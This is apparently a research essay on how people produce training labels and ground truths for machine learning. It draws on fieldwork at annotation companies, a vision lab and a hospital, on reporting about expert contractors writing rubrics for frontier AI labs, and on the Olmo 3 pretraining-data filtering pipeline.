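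Annotators tried each new kind of task for about an hour, and the centre proposed their average speed to the client as a target. One team lead said his team had found 50 tasks an hour realistic, but the client wanted 60 to 70. An annotator has 72 seconds for each task at 50 an hour, and about 51 seconds at 70. The client had the final say, and managers had a reason not to argue too hard because they were asking the same clients for more work. One centre checked every task at its own expense, hoping the client would later pay for checkers.

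Clients changed their instructions during projects, and teams met regularly to hear about new rules and priorities. One manager described clients using these changes to press for faster work, saying that a new batch was slightly different, so the team might now be able to speed up. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues don't follow any rule change through to the finished labels, so it isn't clear whether anyone went back to the labels made under the old rules.

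### What the counts left out

A one-hour trial can't measure how tired people get when they do the same task for weeks. A senior manager at Data Futures said clients didn't acknowledge this.

The counts also left out teamwork. In one video, an adult entered a shop with three children, who raced around picking things up while the adult put several back. Three or four annotators worked on the bill together, each following one child through the shop, then agreed on what the family had taken. The centre's records allowed only one annotator per task, so the group's work was recorded as one person's.

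Help from neighbours probably makes annotators' labels more accurate. But if two neighbours discuss an item and then both label it, their labels are no longer independent, and nobody could tell this from the spreadsheet.

The observer also saw how annotators dealt with items they couldn't settle. One annotator, Teju, had to decide whether two products matched but couldn't tell if one was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the description and weren't sure either. One told her to skip the task, because if their accuracy dropped, they would have to sit through a meeting and a lecture.

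Skipping hard tasks was sensible advice, given how the centre measured accuracy. Suppose 90 of an annotator's 100 tasks are clear and 10 are hard, and she gets 98% of the clear ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Her accuracy is 94.2% if she does them all and 98% if she skips the hard ones, but skipping them leaves the client without labels for the items that most needed a person's judgment. Saeeda and colleagues' interviewees described the same habit and blamed quotas, but at this centre fear of a bad accuracy score was enough to cause it.

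Data Futures gave the researchers access because it wanted to learn about good practice in its own centres, and senior managers helped them choose which five projects to follow. The managers probably didn't pick the worst ones, so the problems may be more serious elsewhere. But two centres that work for one company are too few to judge how common any of this is.

### How a client's categories reach the annotator

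In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied where labels come from. They spent several weeks at two annotation companies in June and July 2019. The Buenos Aires company employed around 200 data workers, many from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid annotators the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia company had about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture or by the label. The researchers also interviewed managers at three other annotation companies and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images, bringing the total to 24 interviews.

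One project in Sofia was for a face recognition model for mobile phones. In a short email, the client told annotators to draw a box around each face and label the person's sex, age group and ethnicity. The choices for ethnicity were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". There was no Middle Eastern option, although the annotators came from the Middle East. The age groups overlapped, so a 16-year-old could be labelled either a girl or a woman.

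The annotators nevertheless found the work easy. Ali, who managed the project and labelled images himself, said nobody had asked him a single question about it. When the researcher doubted that she could tell whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around the woman's eyes and said everything was clear. No photograph can show whether someone is 64 or 66. Harvey and colleagues would class this as impossibility, but the finished label looks as certain as a label on a photograph of a baby.

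When annotators had doubts, the question went up the hierarchy. In Buenos Aires, a reviewer called Elisabeth said that annotators usually asked her, she asked the team leader, the team leader asked the quality department, and the quality department asked the client. In Sofia, the company's founder said they usually obeyed the client's interpretation. Miceli and colleagues found that people at both companies were more likely to ask a superior than to discuss a label with each other or measure their agreement.

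Annotators mostly accepted this arrangement. The client was paying and knew what the product was for, and clear instructions with few categories made short deadlines easier to meet. Elisabeth remembered being certain about her labels on an earlier project until the client said they were all wrong. She concluded that she had been wrong, though the correction established only that her labels weren't the ones the client wanted. When the researchers asked people at the annotation companies to define quality, most said, in some form, that it meant doing what the client expects.

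Annotators can't easily object to a category if they don't know what it is for. In another project, the team in Sofia outlined damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. The founder believed the images were for an insurance app. Ali, who managed this project too, didn't know and hadn't asked. When annotators drew their outlines differently, he called them into the office to work on them together. The founder thought these "alignment meetings" were important because everyone had to understand the images in the same way. Agreement would rise after such a meeting even if the shared understanding was wrong.

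At both companies, several people at different levels could influence a label, but nobody recorded who had decided or why, so it was hard to say afterwards who was responsible.

The hierarchy may be less typical than it looks here, because Miceli and colleagues chose companies with traditional management, where they expected labelling decisions to be easier to trace. They also expected tensions over power to be more visible among vulnerable workers. Language may have affected the results too. The researchers interviewed annotators in Sofia in English, and many spoke it only to a limited extent and gave short, simplified answers. Some who said the labels were obvious may have had doubts they couldn't easily express.

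### A rule that arrived after the labels

The clearest account of a changed instruction comes from interviews in *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022). The researchers couldn't observe annotators at work because of the pandemic, so between December 2020 and July 2021 they held video calls with 25 annotators in India, ten people in several countries who managed annotation, and 12 engineers and others who relied on labelled data. Most of the annotators labelled images for self-driving cars.

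One annotator had worked on a project that required labels for roadside grass. The client rejected the finished work because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel, which the original guideline hadn't mentioned. The two could be hard to tell apart, depending on the season and image quality. The annotator also thought the distinction was sometimes pointless, because if there was a fence in front of the grass, the car would stay at least 30 centimetres from it and never reach either surface. His superiors dismissed this argument as laziness.

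The client may have had a good reason for the rule, since many roads have no fence. But the annotators had followed the guideline they had, and the rejection meant they were blamed for a gap in the instructions. Annotators had to redo rejected tasks on top of their daily target, and everyone Wang and colleagues asked about extra hours said those hours were unpaid. The targets tended to rise as soon as most people could meet them. One annotator's went from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65.

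At these companies, one checker reviewed everything that four or five annotators produced, a senior checker then reviewed a random sample, and a project manager did a final check. After that, the labels were usually about 98% accurate by the companies' own measure. But that measure depends on the guideline, so if nobody has told the checkers to separate grass from gravel, labels that combine them will pass all three checks.

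Annotators had no direct contact with the engineers who used their labels. Their questions went through team leads, and the discussion took place in chat groups, separate from the software that held the labels, so someone who opens the dataset won't find the answers. Annotators typically stayed for only 12 to 18 months, so the people who remember a decision soon leave. Most of the engineers and other data users thought knowing more about how people produced the labels would improve quality, but only one of their companies regularly told annotators how their work had affected the model.

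The gravel story is one annotator's account, and the client might tell it differently. An observer at the company could have compared the guideline with the rejected images.

### Building a ground truth in a research lab

Clients decide what an annotation company's labels should capture, but academic researchers often have to decide this for themselves. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) describes researchers doing so at a European computer science lab, where Jaton stayed from November 2013 to December 2015. (The description of his later book, *The Constitution of Algorithms*, mentions a four-year study, but he also says in an interview with CaMP Anthropology that he spent two years in the lab.) He joined two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher on a project about saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that attract attention.

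People disagree about what attracts their attention, and for years this kept researchers from using ordinary photographs to test programs that predict it. A team solved the problem in 2007 by asking only which object in an image stands out most. They picked 20,840 images that they thought had such an object, and three people drew a rectangle around it in each. The team kept an image only if the three rectangles had at least 80% of their pixels in common, which left about 13,000. This disagreement removed more than a third of the images. The team published the rule, but researchers later compared programs on pictures that were unusually easy to agree about.

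The three researchers Jaton followed wanted a program that could handle messier photographs, with several objects and with faces. No dataset contained the right answers for these, so they made one. They collected 800 images, 632 of which included faces. In one meeting, they decided to avoid photographs of famous basketball players, since viewers might look at a face only because they recognised it.

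The researchers then paid about $950 for 30 crowdworkers to draw rectangles around whatever stood out. They had considered asking for exact outlines, but thought the results would be sloppy or the work would take too long and cost too much. They drew the outlines themselves, which took a week. One of them expected few disputes about where a tree ends, so they didn't ask several people to outline the same object.

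The researchers overlaid all the rectangles for an image to see how strongly the workers agreed about each part. A standard formula removed the weakly marked areas, and each remaining object got a value reflecting the level of agreement about it. Suppose 24 of 30 people mark a face, 12 mark a dog and two mark a distant road sign. The face would get about twice the value of the dog, and the sign would probably disappear. This method keeps far more of the disagreement than the 2007 method did. Users of the dataset can't see which photographs the researchers left out or their reasons, such as the one about basketball players.

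The researchers made these choices in the lab's cafeteria, where Jaton recorded their conversations. Nobody senior imposed the choices, but the researchers did have a deadline. They wanted the crowdworkers to finish in January so that the team could submit a paper in the spring.

A conference rejected the paper in June 2014, mainly because the team had tested its program only on its own dataset. One of the researchers thought this unfair, since most of the older datasets had no more than ten images with faces. Jaton adds that the older programs would have beaten the new one on those datasets. The reviewers' objection was reasonable, because a team can easily design a test that suits its own program, but the older datasets suited the older programs in the same way. A year later, the same program and dataset won a prize at a smaller conference, after the researchers had rewritten the paper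 to emphasise the dataset.

More recent fieldwork also describes work that the finished dataset doesn't show. In *Pixels and Weights*, a dissertation on computer vision labs, Engdahl followed the making of a benchmark, a dataset that researchers use to compare models. He found that its official standards depended on less visible work to coordinate the collaborators. *Invisibility of Computer Vision* (2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork in another lab and is about image data that the scientists fail to notice.

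### Radiologists' labels and radiologists' practice

Experts know the right answer better than crowdworkers do, so using them might resolve these difficulties. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, studied managers who tested this at a large American hospital. The researchers spent 11 months there in 2019, observed 31 meetings and held 22 interviews. The 23 managers were medically trained, and most still worked as radiologists, so they could judge both the tools and the labels.

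The managers evaluated five AI tools that read medical images. All had good published scores, mostly AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a tool scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect tool gets 1. The brain tumour tool's scores measured how well its outlines matched an expert's. The managers then ran pilot studies on the hospital's own cases, for which they had to create a new ground truth.

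| Tool | Published score | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Consensus of two radiologists |
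| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | One radiologist in most cases |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a diagnosis after a year | One radiologist in most cases |

All five tools did worse than the managers had expected. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool had marked half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The managers looked for reasons and found that the tools worked with much less information than a radiologist would use. The ultrasound tool, for example, received two cropped images and no other information about the patient.

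The managers also learned that the radiologists who had read mammograms for the developers hadn't seen the patients' earlier images. The developers had withheld those images so that people and software would have the same information. In ordinary practice, a radiologist who ignored earlier images would be committing malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues describe these readings as the tool's ground truth, but they also report that its ground truth came from biopsies. The readings may instead have been the human results that the tool outperformed. If so, the labels could have been sound, and the problem was that the tool had outperformed radiologists who lacked images they would normally use.

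The managers then began to doubt their own labels. They projected one of the hospital's brain tumour outlines on a screen, noticed patchy areas in it, and found that they would each have drawn it differently. The outline met the hospital's standard, but one manager wondered whether the standard was any good. Bone age was also hard to label, because radiologists use different reference books and don't always agree with their own earlier readings. If one radiologist puts a child's bone age at 10 and another at 11, the average is 10.5, which neither of them gave.

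The pilots couldn't show whether the tools or the hospital's labels were at fault. Three of the tools, for brain tumours, bone age and chest X-rays, moved towards use anyway, because the managers had reasons that didn't depend on exact accuracy. The existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost any tool would improve on it, and a chest X-ray tool that only reordered the queue could do limited harm. The managers couldn't see a benefit from the two breast cancer tools that justified the risk. Longer follow-up could in principle have provided better evidence, since a cancer that a radiologist misses usually becomes apparent eventually. But one manager said that this takes at least a year, and the pilots used follow-ups after three months at most.

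Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels capture experts' "know-what" but not their "know-how". A label records the diagnosis but not how the radiologist reached it, perhaps by comparing old images, ordering another scan or asking a colleague. They are right about the labels, but that doesn't mean a model needs the know-how. If the label comes from a biopsy, a model could learn to predict it without imitating a radiologist. Their argument is strongest where an expert's opinion is the only standard, as with bone age.

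### How disagreements disappear

In the annotation companies, and to some extent in the hospital, people settled disagreements by rank. A checker overruled an annotator, a client overruled the checker, and a senior neuroradiologist's outline of a brain tumour became the standard. Deadlines and budgets determined how long anyone could argue first. The dataset then contained a single label, with no sign that anyone had disagreed. A record of the disagreement might remain elsewhere, as an error against an annotator's name or a message in a chat group, but not where someone using the data would look.

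The fieldwork supports this pattern fairly well, but the studies of annotation companies aren't entirely independent. Ding Wang worked on both Indian studies, and each drew on the research in Buenos Aires and Sofia. The lab in Jaton's study fits the pattern only partly, because three colleagues and a formula settled most questions there, and the dataset kept some of the crowdworkers' disagreement.

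Settling questions by rank is sometimes reasonable. A self-driving car company is entitled to decide that its model should separate grass from gravel, and a senior radiologist may well be right more often than a junior one. It does more harm when the answer isn't up to the client. A client can choose which ethnic groups to list, but annotators still can't tell a person's ethnicity from a photograph.

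Whoever is right, a record of annotators' questions and the client's answers would help. If annotators ask about 400 of 10,000 images, and someone spends two minutes on each noting the image, the question, the answer and who gave it, the record takes about 13 hours. If the client later changes its mind, the team can go straight to those 400 images. Miceli and colleagues recommend this kind of documentation, including whose categories the annotators used and who resolved discrepancies. They want clients to help produce it, since a dataset's history begins with the client's instructions.

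Six years later, *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which argues that people construct every ground truth, found that machine learning still had no standard way to document such choices. Secrecy is one obstacle. The Spanish client in the car project asked Miceli and colleagues not to publish its labels because it considered them a competitive advantage. The benefit of documentation is also uncertain, since none of these researchers tested whether teams that keep such records produce better labels.

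### When annotators had a say

In a few cases, annotators did influence how the work was done. The best example is a project in Buenos Aires, where a large local corporation asked several annotation companies to label the same video from a petrol station and planned to hire whichever did best. It wanted them to count and classify the vehicles but supplied no categories. Three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst worked out the categories together. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. As they watched, the annotators suggested adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and the analyst agreed.

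The annotators had more influence here than in any other project in the study, but they didn't feel free to decide for themselves. They worried about what the client expected and, according to the analyst, tried to guess what it would value most. To work much faster, the team gave each annotator one category to count, but then nobody could check the counts, and the analyst said the client wouldn't pay for a second look. An SUV could easily have been counted in two categories or in none.

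Wang and colleagues found only one annotator whose suggestion a client had adopted. He proposed a magnifying-glass button to make small images easier to enlarge. The button changed the software but not the meaning of any label. The suggestion about grass behind fences, which would have changed a label, was not adopted.

In these studies, annotators got their ideas adopted when the client had no rule yet or when the change didn't alter the rules. None of the observers describes an annotator persuading a client to change an existing category, but they watched only a handful of projects, so this doesn't prove it never happens. The practitioners whom Cha and colleagues interviewed said they often revised guidelines after annotators reported edge cases. But many of them wrote the guidelines themselves and dealt directly with the annotators, so a question didn't have to pass through a reviewer,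 a team leader and a quality department to reach someone who could change the rule.

When the hospital's managers prepared the pilot for the chest X-ray tool, they decided that an enlarged heart should count as "normal" instead of "abnormal", which changed how many patients the tool would move up the queue. They knew more about X-rays than the annotators in Sofia knew about insurance, but they were also the client and didn't need anyone's permission to make the change.

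## Contractors' accounts of expert labelling for frontier models

Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable language models, buy much of their expertise through data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI, Handshake AI and Turing. The vendors recruit experts such as lawyers, screenwriters and chemists to write and grade post-training data. Confidentiality agreements keep most of these contractors quiet, so the public evidence comes mainly from journalists, leaked documents and a union survey. These sources document working conditions, but none measured the quality of the resulting data, so any effect of those conditions on quality is an inference.

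### Why labs buy rubrics

*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, is based on interviews with more than 30 workers. It traces the demand for experts to a weakness in earlier training. Vendors had hired thousands of people to write sample answers and grade chatbots' responses, which made the models sound clever but left them unreliable. Programming was the exception, because models could learn from automatic tests of their code. There is no such test for a marketing plan, so labs pay professionals to write down what makes one good.

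Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, said in a podcast interview recorded in October 2025 (Conversations with Tyler, *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*) that ways of measuring success, such as rubrics and software tests, are more valuable than finished work for a model to read. Mercor was paying poets $150 an hour, which Foody justified by saying that a model can apply what they teach it when it serves billions of people.

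Labs first wanted specialists in programming. According to Semafor, when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4, it asked Turing, which supplied software engineers, for programmers whose completed tasks could become training data. By June 2025, OpenAI was ending its work with Scale, which had started out using large numbers of people for simple labelling. OpenAI said it needed more expertise than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The news came days after Meta, a competitor, bought 49% of Scale, but OpenAI said it had begun to leave before that.

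### One task from brief to delivery

Suppose a lab finds that its model is bad at planning meals for large events. It orders 2,000 catering tasks from a vendor, which advertises for chefs. At Mercor, applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer. People who accept an offer sign a contract, agree to a background check and install software that monitors their work. They then join a chat channel with hundreds of others, where managers refer to the lab only as "the client".

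A chef writes a prompt asking for a three-course dinner for 60 wedding guests, with ingredients costing at most €20 a head. Four guests can't eat nuts, six are vegetarian, and the kitchen has one oven. She then writes a rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| No dish for the guests with allergies contains nuts | +5 |
| Every course has a vegetarian choice | +3 |
| Itemised ingredients cost no more than €20 a head | +3 |
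| No two dishes need the oven at the same time | +2 |
| Describes marzipan as safe for the guests with allergies | −5 |

Marzipan contains almonds, so the last line deducts points from an answer that fails to account for this. An answer that gets everything right except the oven scores 11 out of 13.

Three courses of boiled potatoes could get full marks under a chef's rubric for a menu. The chef could add that the menu should suit a wedding, but graders might then disagree about whether lasagne is suitable. Rubrics therefore involve the same conflict between consistency and validity as annotation guidelines. Foody said he wanted some agreement among people who grade poetry, but not too much. He also suggested that experts could repeatedly choose between two answers where a rubric can't capture taste.

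The chef may also have to write a "golden output", her own ideal answer. Some projects also require a reasoning trace, in which the contractor explains every step in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Other contractors check the rubric or use it to grade models' answers. The vendor sends a batch to the lab and pauses the job while the lab tests how the data affects its model. The lab may then order more, ask for something slightly different or end the project.

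According to DigitalToday's summary of an April 2026 Business Insider report, Handshake ran Project Stagecraft for OpenAI with 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers, who earned at least $50 an hour. Handshake reviewed each contractor's work twice, once with an expert from the relevant industry, and OpenAI reportedly did a third review. This should catch many mistakes, but reviewers who work from the same instructions may all miss the same errors.

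### Where the tasks come from

Labs sometimes want only tasks that their model can't yet do, which contractors call "stumpers". OpenAI was already asking members of its expert forum for new questions that OpenAI expected GPT-4 to fail. By asking for stumpers, labs avoid paying for data on what a model already knows, but these tasks get harder to write as models improve. A linguist told Dzieza that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but was lucky to manage one by late 2025, shortly before the project ended.

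Keeping only the tasks that a model fails can also raise the share of tasks with faulty rubrics. Suppose contractors write 1,000 tasks, of which 50 have a faulty rubric that marks good answers wrong. If the model gets 90% of the 950 sound tasks right, the project keeps 95 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones, so about a third of the dataset is faulty. If a later model gets 98% of the sound tasks right, only 19 sound tasks remain and the faulty share rises to 72%. Reviewers therefore have to check whether the model's answer was wrong, and this becomes more important as models improve.

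Some tasks are set in an invented company, a practice Mercor calls world-building. Teams of consultants, bankers or lawyers get email accounts and calendars and produce a hundred or more documents for, say, a mining company that is considering a move into data centres. Another team then uses the documents to write tasks that the model fails. The documents give the tasks a realistic background, but people who spend a few 16-hour days inventing a company probably won't reproduce the outdated files and unexplained abbreviations of a real one.

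Outlook Business's *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* summarises a January 2026 WIRED report that OpenAI also required contractors, recruited with Handshake's help, to upload real work from past or current jobs. They had to submit each file, such as a spreadsheet or presentation, with the request that led to it. OpenAI told them to remove personal and confidential details and offered a ChatGPT-based tool to help. Lawyers warned that this relied heavily on contractors to judge what was confidential. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment*, which covers the same report, adds that contractors could invent examples if they were realistic.

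Real requests are better evidence of what people ask for at work than prompts written for someone else's model, but removing confidential details could damage the requests. For example, a sales forecast may make no sense without the name of the customer who was about to leave.

Other contractors rate chatbot replies to real users. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, reports that hundreds of contractors read users' ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Internal documents show them teaching the model to flatter users less and not to present itself as human. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before contractors see the conversations but acknowledged that some gets through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. These conversations show what users want help with, but a contractor may not know whether the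 advice helped the user.

### Less time for each task

Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, they had to do more in less time for lower pay. A retail expert who wrote stumpers had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. This happens partly because labs change their instructions, which can make tasks take longer than the vendor estimated. The vendor then either cuts pay or tells people to hurry.

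Cutting experts' time by more than half probably makes the data worse, though nobody has shown by how much. A chef, for example, might skip the slowest steps, such as pricing the ingredients or working out when each dish needs the oven. Her rubric could still have the right number of criteria and look complete.

Monitoring may not reveal that a target time is too short. Chris, who used to work in reality television, switched off Mercor's tracking software while he read instructions and when he exceeded the target time, because he was afraid of losing the job. If a task takes five hours and a contractor records three and a half, the target will look realistic in the vendor's records. The one-hour trials at the Indian centres also produced targets that were too optimistic, although the annotators there weren't hiding anything.

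Contractors also compete for tasks. On one of Katya's projects, managers announced new tasks in the chat channel and people worked as fast as they could before the tasks ran out. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, describes Mercor and Scale as platforms where large pools of people work by the project or by the task. Pay per task would add to the pressure to work fast. A contractor paid $100 for a rubric earns $50 an hour if she finishes it in two hours, but $25 an hour if she spends another two hours checking it.

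AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by a technology workers' union and an advocacy group, suggests that time pressure is common in American data work. It draws on a survey of 160 workers and 15 interviews. More than half of those whose tasks had time estimates said the estimates were often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly got tasks without adequate training. Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay when none were available.

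The median pay in the survey was $15 an hour, so many of these workers were probably not the experts that vendors advertise. The report also says that workers' lack of control makes AI systems riskier, which may be true, but a survey of workers can't establish that.

### Changing instructions and unknown purposes

Mercor paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. In an extract published by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes losing seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. She lost access to the documents and the chat channel while writing a rubric. Mercor told her it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. Abrupt endings don't make the finished rubrics wrong, but the teams lost what she had learned about each project's hard cases.

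The clearest risk to consistency arose when Mercor replaced a project in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. In November 2025, Mercor ended that project early and invited people to do the same work on a new one at $16 an hour. The new project had no team leads or help channel, and workers could no longer message each other privately. They filled the main channel with questions, including whether they had to redo their assessments. The annotators in Buenos Aires could at least send questions up a long hierarchy, but workers on the new Mercor project probably had to guess when the instructions didn't cover a video.

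Even when managers were present, their answers could be unhelpful. Workers in several professions complained of contradictory instructions, and Chris said that managers might answer a careful question with a picture of a corgi and the words "Use your judgment". Telling contractors to use their judgment makes sense if the lab wants a range of opinions, but the contractors couldn't tell whether it did, and they feared dismissal if they guessed wrong.

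Mercor's spokesperson told Dzieza that this is contract work, which can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. That describes the contracts fairly but doesn't explain how annotators should settle unclear cases without help.

Contractors often don't know what their labels are for. Ernest, a former online tutor, marked to the millisecond when people in audio clips started and stopped speaking. He assumed he was helping a chatbot hold more natural conversations. If so, it might matter whether an "I see" was an interruption or just a sign that someone was listening, which would hardly matter for a plain transcript. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose needs a rule for each such case, and the people writing the rules have to anticipate those cases.

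Labs have reasons for secrecy. Metz reports that Meta's investment in Scale raised concerns that Meta would learn about its rivals' AI development. Hiding the client's name may also reduce bias, since a contractor who knows which company made a chatbot could favour it. Hiding what the labels are for is harder to justify. Contractors on Project Stagecraft were told in its guide that the tasks would help evaluate a model's abilities, so a lab can share at least some of this information.

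### Undisclosed use of AI

Paid annotators began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. The researchers estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a program that looked for AI-written text. Chatbots are particularly well suited to summarising, so this isn't a good estimate of chatbot use among experts writing rubrics in 2026.

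There are reports of experts being dismissed for using AI, but no measured rate. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a second article for 404 Media, draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who worked on OpenAI projects. According to one document, a single project can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor said this happened "all the time". One admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

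Reviewers have to catch such people without AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They also can't use AI in their own work, even for translation or grammar. They look for repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work, and the instructions tell them to judge the overall pattern rather than any one clue. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, since this would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the reason also makes it harder for an honest contractor to answer the accusation.

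Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 contractors use AI. If reviewers catch half of them and wrongly accuse 2% of the 9,000 who don't, they remove 500 people who used AI and 180 who didn't. More than a quarter of those removed are innocent, and the 500 AI users who remain are probably the best at hiding it.

The retail expert's account suggests how time pressure can lead contractors to use AI. After her target fell to three and a half hours, she asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt that they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to make the prompt sound more human. Using chatbots for the prompt may have done less harm than letting one write the rubric, because the lab could still test whether its model failed the prompt. But the prompt might not be one that anyone in retail would ask.

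Both Cox and Dzieza mention model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on text from other models. A chatbot-written rubric would be a problem even without model collapse, because the lab is paying the chef for knowledge that its model lacks, and a chatbot might leave out the oven too. A team that openly uses an LLM annotator knows which labels to check, but here the team believes that a person wrote them.

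Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Yet the company uses models to check people's work, and Foody said they help to identify experts who are tired or not making an effort. A model can detect a missing answer or a wrong sum, but it might also flag a good rubric as wrong on exactly the point that the model itself gets wrong.

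Cox also spoke to a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and sometimes chose the worst response on purpose, or chose at random. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too. If several people rate each response, they can outvote a saboteur, and Dawid and Skene's method could identify one. Bad ratings from a sole rater stay in the data unless a reviewer notices them.

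### What outsiders can't see

Most of the workers in these reports are anonymous, and many have reason to be angry. Cox's articles invited people who review prompts to contact him, and the union's survey was voluntary. The survey invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said one aim was to support organisations that build workers' power. People with complaints were therefore probably more likely to take part. But current contractors risk their jobs by talking, so some serious problems may also be missing from these reports.

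Some of the accounts are positive. Katya enjoyed her first project, which allowed several hours for each task, and a playwright told Dzieza about making $10,000 a month. The internal documents are better evidence of the rules than any one person's memory, but they don't show how well reviewers followed them. Vendors' statements don't show this either, and vendors have an interest in making their checks sound effective.

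The largest gap in the contractors' accounts is what happens to their work after delivery. A lab that sees no improvement from a batch can discard it, so rushed or AI-written work may never reach a released model. But a batch can improve a model overall and still teach it some mistakes. The practitioners Cha and colleagues interviewed had trouble telling which part of a data change had improved a score, and a lab that adds thousands of rubrics at once may have the same difficulty.

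A lab or vendor could measure the effect of haste by randomly giving some chefs eight hours to write a rubric for a prompt and others three and a half, then asking independent experts to look for errors without knowing how long each writer had. At $50 an hour, 100 rubrics from each group would cost $57,500, plus the reviewers' fees. Labs may already have run such comparisons, but none of these sources reports one.

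## How data for language models is filtered and generated

A pretraining corpus is far too large for anyone to read, so teams use programs to select which pages to keep. People choose the programs, the cut-offs and the tests used to judge those choices.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest published accounts of how data for language models is filtered and generated. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, built the Olmo 3 language models and released their pretraining data, Dolma 3, with the code that produced it.

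### From 252.6 billion documents to 3.15 billion

The team started with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, dating from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. The snapshots contain about 250 billion documents.

| Stage | Web documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Raw snapshots | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After rule-based and English filters | 38.7 billion | 15.3% |
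| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

Even Common Crawl's raw snapshots contain only a selection of web pages. Paris et al. (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no filter can recover a page that Common Crawl never fetched.

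**Text extraction.** A raw web page contains menus, adverts and computer code as well as the text that people read. A program called Resiliparse pulled out the text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus usually called DCLM, compared Resiliparse and a similar program with the ready-made text files that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on text from either program scored at least 2.5 points higher on an average of benchmarks than models trained on the Common Crawl files. Resiliparse also ran eight times faster than the other program. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that open extractors often corrupt or drop mathematics and code, so Beam's developers wrote their own. They also separated technical pages early and filtered them differently.

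The Olmo team used rules to remove pages from blocklisted sites, very short and very long pages, pages with too few letters and digits, and pages with repetitive text. It also deleted lines with phrases such as "items in cart" and kept only pages that a classifier scored as English. The length rule removed about 40% of the original pages, and the rule on letters and digits removed another 22%. A later rule removed every page with fewer than five sentences, so it would remove a correct four-sentence answer. The whole stage cost about $11,300 in computing, or a dollar for every 22 million documents, while a dollar would pay for only ten human labels at ten cents each.

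How much a rule removes depends on when it runs. The English filter removed only 2.4% of the original pages, probably because earlier rules had already caught most pages in other languages. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied an English filter directly to Common Crawl text, which removed all but 28.2% of it.

**Duplicates.** Two-thirds of the documents that passed the rules were exact copies of others, partly because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly. *CuraWeb* (2026), which presents a newer corpus from the same years of Common Crawl, reports that removing exact copies made an even larger cut, from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

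Near-copies are harder to find than exact copies. To detect them, the Olmo team represented each document by its overlapping sequences of five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two documents have 100 sequences each and share 90, their similarity is 90/110, or 0.82.

Comparing every pair among 12.7 billion documents would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ comparisons. The team used a shortcut called MinHash, which gives each document a fingerprint of 286 numbers, arranged in 26 groups of 11. Any one number matches between two documents with a probability equal to their similarity, s. The program treats two documents as possible copies if all 11 numbers match in at least one group, which happens with probability

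1 − (1 − s¹¹)²⁶.

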